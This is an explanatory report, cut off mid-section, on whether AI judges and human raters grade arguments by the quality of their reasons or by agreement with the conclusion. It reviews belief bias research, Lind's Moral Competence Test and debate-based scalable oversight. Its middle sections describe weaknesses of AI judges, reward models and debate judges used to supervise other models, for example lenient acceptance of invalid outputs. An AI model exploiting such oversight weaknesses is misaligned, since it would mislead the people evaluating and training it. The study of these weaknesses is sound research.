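# Do AI Judges Rate Arguments by Their Quality or by Whether They Agree with the Conclusion?

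## What it means to rate an argument fairly

Rating an argument means judging how well its reasons support its conclusion. People find it hard to separate this from whether they agree with the conclusion, and psychologists have studied the confusion for decades. It now matters for language models too, because AI developers use them to grade other models' answers and to train those models, and some researchers want them to decide debates between AI systems.

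For *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) wrote a deliberately weak argument that abortion should remain legal in the United States. Its premises are that doctors have performed abortions for a long time, that each state can impose its own restrictions since the fall of Roe v. Wade, and that Joe Biden, the president at the time, believes women's right to abortion must be protected. The argument is weak because it relies almost entirely on one politician's endorsement. The researchers used it in an experiment with 152 American adults. Each participant first rated how true they found eight political claims, on a seven-point scale, and then graded the quality of one argument about each claim, on a six-point scale.

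For arguments in favour of a claim, the grade rose by about 0.30 points with each step up the belief scale. The firmest supporter is six steps above the firmest opponent, and so would grade the same paragraph about 1.8 points higher. That difference is larger than the 1.45-point gap between the study's good arguments and its appeals to authority. Based on these averages, which pool all eight topics, a firm supporter of legal abortion would grade the Biden argument slightly higher than a firm opponent would grade a well-reasoned argument for the same conclusion.

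### What a grade can report

A supporter who gives the Biden argument five out of six may mean that its conclusion is true, or that a president's endorsement is a decent reason to accept that conclusion. She may also just have enjoyed reading something from her own side. The researchers' question was about the reasons, but her score would be five in all three cases.

Logicians distinguish the truth of a conclusion from the support an argument gives it. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Every line is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. An argument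 can also be invalid even when every line is true: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Those statements were all true while he was pope, but the same reasoning would make a pope of anyone else who lived there. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false.

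Few everyday arguments aim to be valid. Their premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, so their strength is a matter of degree. For arguments that generalise from past cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) offers one way to picture strength, as the share of possible situations fitting the premises in which the conclusion also holds. A valid argument scores 100%, and a good everyday argument scores high but below 100%. New information can weaken an everyday argument but not a valid one. For example, a doctor's recommendation becomes a worse reason to take a drug when you learn that the manufacturer pays the doctor.

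Background knowledge has a legitimate part in judging everyday arguments, and no mechanical test settles how strong they are, so researchers have to choose a standard of quality. Deans-Browne and colleagues based their good arguments on ones already used in public debate, mostly from a nonpartisan website, and built defects into the others. They describe an older test, by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in which eight philosophy experts confirmed the ratings of argument strength. Both methods can be disputed, because people who disagree about abortion may also disagree about which considerations count as strong reasons.

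From here on, a fair rater is one whose grade rises when the reasons improve and does not change when only the rater's agreement with the conclusion does. A fair rater does not have to be neutral. Someone who is certain that abortion should be legal can still give the Biden argument a two.

### Belief bias, myside bias and motivated reasoning

Psychologists have several overlapping names for failures of fairness. One is belief bias, the tendency to accept or reject an argument because its conclusion is believable or unbelievable, whatever the reasoning. For example, someone who accepts the John Paul II argument because he was in fact a pope is showing belief bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) measured the bias with eight syllogisms. Logic and believability agreed in four of them and conflicted in the other four, of which two were valid with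 an unbelievable conclusion and two were invalid with a believable one. Each conflicting syllogism was paired with a non-conflicting one, and participants showed the bias on a pair if they got the conflicting one wrong and the other right.

In Quillette's *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020), Stanovich describes myside bias as evaluating evidence, generating evidence and testing hypotheses in a way that favours one's prior opinions and attitudes. A rater with this bias gives higher marks to arguments for their own position on a disputed matter than to equally good arguments against it. Myside bias is close to belief bias. In one of Stanovich's examples, liberals find it easier than conservatives to recognise a valid syllogism as valid when it concludes that marijuana should be legal.

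The practical difference lies in whose belief is at stake. The classic belief-bias experiments use conclusions on which everybody agrees, so the experimenter can label them believable or unbelievable in advance. With abortion or gun control no such label exists, and the experimenter has to ask each rater where they stand. The same holds for a language model. A tester who wants to know whether a model marks down counterarguments must first find out what the model's position is. (Confirmation bias is a broader term, which also covers how people search for information and what they remember.)

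To call someone's reasoning motivated is to make a claim about what caused it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes reasoning driven by the goal of being accurate from reasoning driven by the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that people need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer before they can believe the conclusion they prefer. They search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it, without noticing that the search is lopsided. For example, a student who wants to believe in her academic prospects recalls more past successes than failures, then draws an inference that seems reasonable to her.

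However, a person with no such wish could give the same ratings. Kunda acknowledged that critics in the 1970s had reinterpreted the whole body of evidence this way, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, make the same objection to research on political bias. Party and belief tend to go together, but not always. In one survey they cite, 53% of conservative Republicans thought that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree. Researchers who record only a reader's party cannot tell whether the reader is defending a political identity or relying on existing beliefs. Bago and colleagues therefore measured both party and belief.

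Much of what follows concerns how much ratings change depending on whether the judge agrees with the conclusion. A tester can measure this without knowing why the ratings change. This is helpful when testing AI systems, because it is far from clear what would count as a language model wanting a conclusion to be true.

### AI systems that grade

An AI judge is a language model used to score an answer, rank several answers or choose between two. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the usual formats: picking the better of two responses, scoring a response against a rubric, and deciding whether a piece of code is correct when there are no adequate tests to run. People use AI judges mostly because they cost less than human graders. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software developers who must decide every few weeks whether to switch to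 a newly released model and cannot afford to have people grade each one's output.

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person or another model rated higher. They then use its scores to train a second model to produce answers that score well. The reward model's mistakes therefore become part of what the second model learns, whereas an AI judge's mistake may spoil only one evaluation.

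*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges and reward models for twelve known biases and found that even strong models remained highly susceptible to several. Some of the best-known biases concern surface features of an answer, such as its length or its use of phrases like "studies show". *BiasScope* (2026) describes the bias closest to the subject of this report, fallacy-oversight bias, in which a judge looks only at whether the conclusion is correct and misses equivocation, false causes or circular reasoning in the argument. A judge without an answer key can check correctness only against its own beliefs, so in practice grading by correctness means grading by agreement.

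A debate judge, which may be a person or a model, reads an exchange between two AI debaters who argue for opposite answers, then decides which answer is right, often stating how confident it is. The role comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Someone who cannot verify a long technical answer may still be able to follow two experts who attack each other's case, and researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. The judge's decisions could then be used to train systems more capable than the judge.

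Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI expert argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions and then decides. The judge in a consultancy may never hear the other side, but the judge in a debate with two answers always hears a case against their initial belief. Debate therefore depends on judges who can recognise a good counterargument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

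### Why one rating is not enough

In this invented example, two judges each grade four arguments from one to six. One judge considers only the reasons, and the other considers only the conclusion.

| Argument | Judge who grades the reasons | Judge who grades the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Good, for a conclusion the judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Weak, for a conclusion the judge accepts | 3 | 5 |
| Good, for a conclusion the judge rejects | 5 | 3 |
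| Weak, for a conclusion the judge rejects | 3 | 3 |

We can't tell from a single five which judge gave it. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if they all come from the top and bottom rows, where the two judges agree exactly. Ordinary tests of AI judges can easily have this problem. Correct answers tend to come with sound reasoning and wrong answers with faulty reasoning, and a capable judge often knows the correct answer beforehand, so it could do very well without reading the reasoning.

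Accuracy scores have the same defect. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 90.4% of the time after reading debates, but it had chosen correctly 84.85% of the time before reading them, so its accuracy rose by less than six percentage points. For this reason, the researchers record what each judge believes at the start. In their main design, they also make about half of the judges "grounded", meaning they start with the correct belief about the general topic, and half "erroneous", meaning they start with the incorrect one. An erroneous judge cannot reach the right answer just by keeping its initial belief.

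A judge can also get a high overall score while barely distinguishing valid outputs from invalid ones. Jain and colleagues found that AI judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of the outputs in a test are valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% is right about 89% of the time, even though it accepts three quarters of the invalid outputs. This is a bias towards leniency rather than agreement, but the remedy is similar, which is to report results for valid and invalid outputs separately.

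A crossed design does this for arguments by varying quality and agreement independently, so that all four rows of the table occur. The quality effect is the average grade for good arguments minus the average for weak ones. The agreement effect is the average grade for arguments whose conclusion the rater accepts minus the average for those whose conclusion the rater rejects. The judge who grades the reasons has a quality effect of two and an agreement effect of zero, and the judge who grades the conclusion has the reverse.

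Real raters respond to both an argument's quality and their agreement with its conclusion. The abortion argument came from an experiment of this kind, in which every claim had good and defective arguments on both sides and participants were randomly assigned which ones they saw. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority, the largest quality effect in the experiment. Ratings differed by about 1.95 points between opposite ends of the belief scale, averaged over arguments for and against. The Moral Competence Test, a questionnaire from moral psychology, applies the same idea to one person at a time and summarizes the result as a single number, the C-score.

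A crossed design cannot settle whether an agreement effect is a mistake. Researchers disagree about that and about how large the effect will prove to be in AI systems. One view is that raters mostly grade the conclusion, and that the quality of the reasons matters less. Another is that counting prior belief can be rational, because an argument for something improbable is more likely to contain an error or come from an unreliable source. A third is that the bias is a weakness of limited reasoners that fades as models become more capable and work through an argument before grading it.

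## How the Moral Competence Test scores fairness to counterarguments

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz in Germany, published his test in 1978 as the Moral Judgment Test and renamed it the Moral Competence Test in 2014. He defines moral competence as the ability to settle problems and conflicts on the basis of one's own moral principles, through thinking and discussion rather than violence, deceit or submission to others. People who reject every argument from the other side can't settle much by discussion. Lind therefore measures moral competence with a single task, rating arguments about a controversial decision by their moral quality rather than by whether one agrees with them.

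The task comes from a 1974 paper by the psychologist Charles Keasey, *The Influence of Opinion-agreement and Qualitative Supportive Reasoning in the Evaluation of Moral Judgments*. As the title indicates, Keasey's experiments dealt with how agreement with a moral judgment and the quality of the reasoning behind it may influence people's evaluation of it. According to Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, Keasey observed that most people have little ability to go by the quality of the reasoning, which is why Lind chose the task.

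Most psychological questionnaires add up a person's answers and treat inconsistency between them as measurement error. Lind wanted to study the inconsistency itself, so he followed the psychologist Egon Brunswik and built the Moral Competence Test as an experiment. In *From Donders' Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*, Lind (2017) describes a fully crossed design with three factors: six types of argument, two sides of the question and two stories. Every participant rates all 24 of the resulting arguments.

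### The stories and the six types of argument

In one story, the doctor's dilemma, a doctor carries out euthanasia on a sick woman. In the other, the workers' dilemma, two workers break the law in a conflict with their company. After each story, participants rate how much they agree with what the characters did, on a scale from -3 to +3. They then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it, from -4 (completely reject) to +4 (completely accept). The test takes about ten minutes.

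Lind based the six types of argument on the six stages through which the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought moral reasoning develops. In *Moral Competence and Moral Judgment Measures in Association with Indices of Impartiality*, Faiciuc (2023) quotes Lind's brief descriptions of the types. Type 1 arguments appeal to force, where the stronger party gets its way. Type 2 arguments appeal to exchange, or treating others as they treat you. Type 3 arguments appeal to solidarity with family, friends or another group, and type 4 arguments to law and order. Type 5 arguments rest on keeping promises and contracts, and type 6 arguments on principles that everyone would have to follow. In Kohlberg's theory, higher-numbered types reflect more adequate reasoning.

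Each story has one argument of each type on each side. *Predicting Moral Judgment Competence from Developmental Building Blocks and Moral Emotions* (McDaniel, 2007) includes the type 6 pair for the doctor's dilemma. The argument in favour is that the doctor had to follow his conscience, and that the woman's condition justified an exception to the duty to preserve life. The argument against is that protecting life is everyone's highest duty, and that we have no clear moral test for telling mercy killing from murder. A participant who values type 6 reasoning should rate both about equally, whatever she thinks of euthanasia.

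Several experts on Kohlberg's theory reviewed the arguments to check that each belonged to its type, and Lind revised them in response. The scoring also depends on the two arguments in a pair being equally convincing, which is a separate question. Someone who finds the conscience argument better on its merits loses points, just as she would if she favoured it because she supports euthanasia.

"Quality" also means something different here than in the abortion experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, who built defects such as an appeal to authority into their weak arguments. In Lind's test, a better argument appeals to a higher kind of moral consideration, though it may still be badly reasoned.

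### Calculating the C-score

The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's 24 ratings that follows the type of argument:

C = 100 × (sum of squares for argument type) / (total sum of squares)

The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared differences between each of the 24 ratings and the person's average rating. The sum of squares for argument type is calculated the same way, but with each rating replaced by the person's average for arguments of that type. McDaniel sets out an equivalent method that is easier by hand. Both calculations subtract a correction, which is the square of the sum of all 24 ratings, divided by 24. The total sum of squares is the sum of the 24 squared ratings minus this correction. For argument type, the four ratings for each type are added up, and the sum of squares is the sum of the six squared totals, divided by four, minus the correction.

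Here are invented ratings for the twelve arguments in one story. The rater prefers the higher types, but she rates every argument on her own side three points higher than its counterpart on the other side.

| Type of argument | Side she agrees with | Other side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (force) | -1 | -4 | -2.5 |
| 2 (exchange) | 0 | -3 | -1.5 |
| 3 (group solidarity) | 1 | -2 | -0.5 |
| 4 (law) | 2 | -1 | 0.5 |
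| 5 (contracts) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 (universal principles) | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Her twelve ratings average zero, so the total sum of squares is the sum of the squared ratings, which is 31 for each side and 62 altogether. In the sum of squares for type, each average in the last column counts twice because it stands for two ratings: 2 × (6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 6.25) = 35. Her ratings average 1.5 on her own side and -1.5 on the other, so the sum of squares for agreement is 12 × 1.5² = 27. Since 35 + 27 = 62, type and agreement account for all the variation in her ratings. Her C-score is 100 × 35/62, or about 56.

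If she favoured her own side by one point instead of three, the agreement sum would fall from 27 to 3 and her score would rise to 92. The change is steep because gaps are squared, so a gap three times as wide counts nine times as much.

On the full test she would also score 56 if she answered the second story the same way. But if she reversed her preferences there, favouring appeals to force and rejecting universal principles, the two patterns would cancel and she would score zero. The C-score therefore rises with consistency between stories as well as between sides.

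To score 100, a rater has to give all four arguments of a type the same rating and rate some types differently from others. A rater who gives +4 to every argument on her own side and -4 to every argument on the other side scores 0, because every type then has the same average.

The calculation does not use the participants' own opinions of the doctor and the workers. Favouring one's own side lowers the score only by adding to the total variation, and this causes some of the difficulties described below.

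### What people score

Lind reports that group averages are rarely above 30 and concludes that most people judge arguments mostly or even solely by whether they agree with them. More recently, the 717 Czech students tested in *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* (Zielina, Pinkasová and colleagues, 2025) also averaged below 30, at 25.7, with individual scores from 0 to 77. According to McDaniel, even people with very high scores tend to rate counterarguments slightly lower than supporting ones. Lind's group has an adjusted index that allows for this, but it correlates so closely with the C-score (above 0.95) that researchers rarely use it.

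Lind also claims that people's inner moral orientations have some influence on their behaviour in experiments only if they score above about 20. He says that people who lack moral competence follow the majority or obey an authority, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

Random answers can also reach this threshold. If someone fills in the form's 24 ratings at random, the averages for the six types will still differ a little by luck, and the C-score counts those differences as if they were preferences. For six groups of four ratings, luck accounts for 5/23 of the variation on average, so the expected score is about 22, and roughly half of such forms would score above 20. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024) gave the test to two versions of ChatGPT in 2023. The older version averaged 19.3, no higher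 than random ratings would, and the newer one averaged 29.0.

The Czech students' average of 25.7 doesn't show that they were answering almost at random. A real preference for some types of argument pushes the score above 22, and a strong leaning towards one's own side pushes it below, so a score in the twenties can come from both at once. It could also come from someone who didn't read the arguments. Lind's threshold might still be a useful rule of thumb if behaviour does change around it, but it can't mark the point where the ability to judge arguments begins.

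Luck also explains much of an oddity in the Czech results. Zielina and colleagues calculated scores for each story separately as well, and these averaged 43.6 for the workers and 38.9 for the doctor, far above the full score. With only two ratings per type, random answers would average about 45. The 56 in the worked example should therefore be set against these single-story figures and not against 25.7. (The full score is also lower because people don't prefer the same types in both stories.)

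Lind's evidence that the test measures an ability, and not just an attitude, comes from asking people to fake their answers. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues showed that people can make their moral orientation look more advanced when told to. Lind gave the same kind of instruction to people taking his own test, and he reports that they failed to raise their C-scores.

This is a sensible check, since people can fake an attitude but not a skill they lack. But the participants may not have known what would count as a better answer. People trying to look more moral would naturally rate lofty arguments higher, which does little for the score if they also rate arguments on their own side higher. Someone who knew the formula and could recognise the six types could easily score 100. The failed attempts therefore show only that people do not find the right strategy unaided, and they might be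 able to follow it if told.

### Preferring the wrong arguments

The score doesn't depend on which types of argument a rater prefers. A rater would score 100 by giving +4 to every appeal to force, +3 to every appeal to exchange, and so on down to -1 for universal principles, regardless of side. A rater with the opposite preferences would get the same score. Both are fair to counterarguments in the sense that they treat the two sides alike, but the first consistently favors the arguments that the test's author considers worst.

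Lind answers that such people hardly exist. Participants could rank the six types in 720 different ways, yet he reports that study after study has found the order Kohlberg predicted, with almost no exceptions. He also reports that people with higher C-scores prefer the higher types more clearly. Besides calculating the C-score, researchers can add up the four ratings for each type to get what Lind calls moral orientations, from which they could easily identify an admirer of force.

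This is a good reply for human participants, but it depends on facts about people. Anyone testing a new kind of rater would have to check the orientations before treating a high C-score as a good result.

### Bias, carelessness and flat ratings

A low score is harder to interpret, because a biased rater and an erratic one can get the same C-score. If the biased rater in the worked example swapped her two ratings for types 2, 4 and 6, she would be erratic instead, favouring her own side by three points on half the types and the other side by three points on the rest. Her average for each type and her total variation would not change, so she would still score 56. But both sides would now average zero, and her agreement sum would fall from 27 to 0.

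Lind's conclusion that most people judge mostly by agreement does not follow from low C-scores alone. The variation that doesn't follow argument type may come from agreement, from differences between the stories or from inconsistency. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind says that numerous studies have found people guided by "opinion conformity", accepting the arguments that match their opinion and rejecting the rest. That claim needs a direct measure of agreement. A researcher who knows which side each participant took can get one by calculating the agreement sum from the same 24 ratings. McDaniel mentions an optional index that compares a participant's ratings of the two sides while taking their opinion into account, but the C-score is the only result she calculates from the test in her own study.

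Small changes in rating can also greatly alter the score of someone who uses little of the scale. A rater who gives +3 to everything except the four type 6 arguments, which get +4, scores 100. If she gives one of those +4s to a type 5 argument instead, her score drops to 55. For a consistent rater who spread her ratings from -1 to +4, the same slip would lower the score by only about two points. If a rater gives everything +4, her ratings don't vary, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The score is then 0 by convention, which McDaniel interprets as an inability to tell the types apart. That may be right, but the participant may also have been bored or have thought that all the arguments deserved a hearing.

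A standard check for this kind of instability is how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another. Faiciuc notes that Lind advises against using this check on his test, which makes sense because the test is meant to measure the differences between a person's ratings. But without it, users don't get the usual warning that a particular score is unreliable. Lind also says that researchers should use the test to evaluate theories and teaching methods, and never to judge individual people. He worries that high stakes corrupt tests, but his rule also limits the damage from flat ratings, because accidents that raise one person's score and lower another's tend to cancel out in a group average. That average still includes the 22 points that come from luck.

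### Kohlberg's types as a standard of quality

Many psychologists reject Kohlberg's claim that appeals to universal principles are better than appeals to law or loyalty. Rashid and colleagues note that critics say Kohlberg based his theory only on male participants. Jonathan Haidt and others have argued that loyalty, respect for authority and purity are moral values in their own right, and that conservatives care about them more than liberals do.

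Trups-Kalne and Dimdins (2017), in *Relation between Social Conservatism, Moral Competence, Moral Orientations*, looked for a political slant in C-scores in two samples of Latvian residents (348 and 361 people). More conservative participants had slightly lower C-scores in both samples. C-scores correlated at -0.16 with self-rated conservatism and, in the second sample, at -0.23 with a longer scale of social conservatism. Participants who attached more importance to loyalty, authority and purity also tended to have lower scores (correlations of -0.29 and -0.25).

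Conservatives may be less fair to counterarguments. Trups-Kalne and Dimdins suggest another explanation, that conservatives have more to weigh up. A participant who cares only about harm and fairness can apply those standards to each argument fairly easily. One who also cares about loyalty and authority has to balance more considerations, including some the test's designers did not plan for, so her ratings will look less consistent. The correlations are small and fit either explanation.

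The score depends on how arguments are sorted into six types, not on how those types are ranked, so a conservative who consistently rates appeals to law above appeals to universal principles can score 100. But suppose a participant judges each argument by whether its factual assumptions are plausible. She may rate one type 4 argument high and another low, for reasons unrelated to her opinion of the doctor. This will lower her C-score, even though she is being entirely fair to both sides. Lind can answer that the types are real, because people's ratings of neighbouring types, such as 4 and 5, correlate more closely than their ratings of distant ones, as Kohlberg's theory predicts. This is decent evidence that participants notice the differences between types, but not that a good judge of arguments would rate them by type.

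James Rest, who developed a competing questionnaire called the Defining Issues Test, accepted Kohlberg's ranking and based his main score on it. The score measures how much importance people give to the highest types, so it avoids rewarding a preference for bad arguments. Lind objects that such tests hold people to an outside standard instead of their own principles, and that they contain no moral task. The second objection matters more for fairness to counterarguments, because a person may sincerely prefer principled reasoning and still be unable to recognise it when an opponent uses it.

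### Whether the score goes with anything else

If the C-score measures what Lind says it does, people with higher scores should have more democratic attitudes and be less dogmatic. Donald Biggs and Robert Colesante tested this in 2015 with two American samples totalling 772 people, in a study summarised in the Online Ethics Center's entry *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*. The results met Lind's own criteria, since participants preferred the types in the expected order and their preferences for neighbouring types were correlated. But once Biggs and Colesante controlled for which types people preferred, those with higher C-scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic.

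That is the reverse of what the theory predicts. This may be because the C-score rewards rigid consistency. Someone who applies the same rule to every argument regardless of the details will score well, and a dogmatist may too. Lind's theory contains a defence. Following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, he holds that moral orientation and moral competence are two aspects of the same behaviour, which researchers can distinguish but can't separate. On that view, controlling for people's preferences also removes part of their competence. The defence is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with Lind's claim that his test measures the two aspects distinctly.

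Faiciuc asked whether people who are impartial towards arguments are also impartial towards other people. She gave 90 fine-arts students the test and a questionnaire about when they would hide the truth for someone else's benefit. Some questions were about a person close to them and others about a stranger. She counted students as more impartial if their answers differed less between the two, and she expected more impartial students to have higher C-scores. Among the 69 students who favoured people close to them at least as much as strangers in every situation, the correlation was -0.07, not significantly different from zero. Over three studies, a different test of moral judgment seemed to reflect this kind of impartiality better than Lind's did.

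Her result is a reason to doubt that the C-score measures moral competence in general. It is much weaker evidence about whether the score measures fairness to counterarguments, because treating a stranger like a friend differs from treating an opponent's argument like one's own, and the questionnaire about hiding the truth contained no opposing arguments to rate.

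## The view that raters mostly grade the conclusion

People who hold this view, as Keasey and Lind did about moral arguments, claim that a rater's opinion of the conclusion affects the grade more than the quality of the reasons does, even when the instructions ask only about the reasons. They can accept that raters notice some bad reasoning. Low C-scores alone can't show that people grade the conclusion. Better evidence comes from experiments that record what each rater believes, or that use conclusions everyone finds believable or absurd.

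### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

Syllogisms make the clearest test because their validity is beyond dispute. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) built its syllogisms by rearranging the same few words. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. That argument is valid and its conclusion is obviously true. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another valid argument, which concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive. Swapping the two terms only in the conclusion makes either version invalid.

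The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. In the first experiment, each student read four short passages written like news articles and said whether a conclusion followed, assuming the passage was true. In the second, some students saw the premises without a passage and some did not have to explain their answers, but neither change made much difference. In the third, the instructions told students twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the statements given. The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion. The last two rows are differences between averages of the four rows above them.

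| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Effect of believability | 65 | 39 | 50 |
| Effect of validity | 19 | 35 | 36 |

When logic and belief conflicted, students were right 27% of the time in the first experiment and 48% and 43% of the time in the later ones. All three figures are below the 50% expected from guessing.

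But the table shows that validity influenced the students more than those figures suggest. Believability mattered more than three times as much as validity in the first experiment, which had only 24 participants, but barely more than validity in the second, which was the largest. Evans and colleagues described the effects of logic and belief as equally substantial. Their data support the claim that belief strongly affects judgments of validity, but only weakly support the claim that it dominates them.

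The researchers also recorded students thinking aloud as they worked. In roughly a quarter of the recordings, the student went from the premises to the conclusion, as the task required. In most of the rest, the student either started from the conclusion or never mentioned the premises. Students who mentioned only the conclusion followed their beliefs in about 70% of the cases where belief and logic conflicted. Those who started from the premises did better, but they still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

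The third experiment suggests that the same student could follow the logic on one problem and belief on the next, rather than some students reasoning and others just going by what they believed. It gave each student two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that one, 8 accepted the other.

Validity made more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable. One explanation is that people accept conclusions they believe and check the logic only of those they don't. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (1992). The rival explanation is that people misunderstand logical necessity. When the premises leave a conclusion open, they think they can accept it because it is true. The recordings favour this second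 explanation, since even students who considered the premises were swayed more by a believable invalid conclusion than by an unbelievable valid one. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found that belief bias increased on complex problems. That also counts against selective scrutiny, because someone who accepts a believable conclusion on sight never gets as far as the complex logic.

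### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

On political questions, raters disagree about which conclusions are believable. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies on whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates before and after states introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so a preference for one method could not explain a preference for one finding.

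Supporters and opponents rated how convincing each study was on a scale from -8 to +8. Supporters gave an average of 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and -1.8 to the study that found none. Opponents gave them -2.1 and 0.1. Each group also rated the study that agreed with it as better conducted, by 3.1 points among supporters and 1.8 among opponents.

These gaps are fairly modest on a 17-point scale, and Lord and colleagues had selected the participants from a larger class for their strong and consistent opinions. Readers with milder views would presumably have shown smaller gaps. The experiment also included no deliberately bad study, so we can't tell from it whether opinion mattered more than quality.

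The paper is better known for another result, that participants who had read both studies said they had moved further towards the side they already favoured. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that genuine polarization of this kind is infrequent after people read mixed evidence. This barely weakens the finding about ratings, because a person can mark down a study and still be influenced by it.

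### Harder scrutiny for counterarguments

Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept evidence for their beliefs at face value and look for flaws in evidence against them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, developed this idea into a step-by-step model. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader judges it right away. If it conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for anything that counts against its premises or conclusion, and adds the results to any other considerations. Arguments that conflict with the reader's beliefs get lower ratings because only they trigger this search.

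Two other explanations predict that people will have about as many thoughts about an argument for their own side as about one against it. One is that people know more arguments for their own side. The other, proposed by Kunda, is that they look for support for the conclusion they prefer, whichever argument they are reading. If Edwards and Smith are right, people should take longer to read arguments against their side and have more thoughts in response, mostly rebuttals.

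To test this, they asked undergraduates at the University of Michigan for their opinions and brought 54 of them back four to six weeks later. Each student rated 14 single-premise arguments, one for each side of seven issues. For example, one argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the opposing one was that it should be kept because an executed person can't commit another crime. They told the students to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise and warned them that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion.

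The warning didn't work very well. On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments. Afterwards, they had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote significantly more rebuttals than those who agreed. Some students made the same point twice in different words, for example that gay couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples and that they can provide as much monitoring and money.

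The two remaining issues were whether to execute murderers under 16 and whether to check drivers' blood alcohol at random. Opinions hardly affected the ratings on these issues, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.16 in size, compared with 0.38 to 0.78 for the others. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these two questions. That may be right, but it limits the view that raters mostly grade the conclusion. Students on opposite sides of these issues disagreed about as much as they did on the death penalty, yet rated the arguments almost evenly, so having an opinion is apparently not enough to make someone rate unfairly.

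The second experiment used only the argument against the death penalty and tested 85 Brown University students with similar knowledge of the topic. Those who disagreed with the argument listed an average of 5.2 thoughts, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. They also wrote about four rebuttals each, while those who agreed wrote about one. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings wrote more rebuttals and repeated themselves more than students whose opinions were just as extreme but less emotional. Emotion therefore seems to make the bias worse, though the model doesn't require any particular motive.

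Edwards and Smith thought their effect was different from belief bias in syllogisms. Most theories treated belief bias as a shortcut people take when a logic problem is too hard, but the arguments in their study were simple. So the evidence from syllogisms against selective scrutiny doesn't automatically apply to their effect. The reading times are good evidence that people treat counterarguments differently. The lists of thoughts are a little less direct, because students wrote them in response to a conclusion without its premise. They show how people attack a position, but perhaps show less about how people examine an argument for it.

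It is also somewhat odd to say that such raters grade the conclusion, since they read counterarguments closely and may have good objections to them. They are unfair because they don't inspect arguments for their own side as closely. Edwards and Smith also tried to make all their arguments moderately strong, so they could not compare the effect of opinion with the effect of quality.

### Separating quality from belief by regression

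Stanovich and West's Argument Evaluation Test, published in 1997, makes that comparison for each person. Participants say how far they agree with various claims and judge the strength of one-sentence arguments that appear in a conversation. The philosophy experts' ratings supply the standard of quality. The researchers then fit an equation to each participant's ratings:

rating = constant + *q* × (experts' rating) + *b* × (participant's own belief) + error

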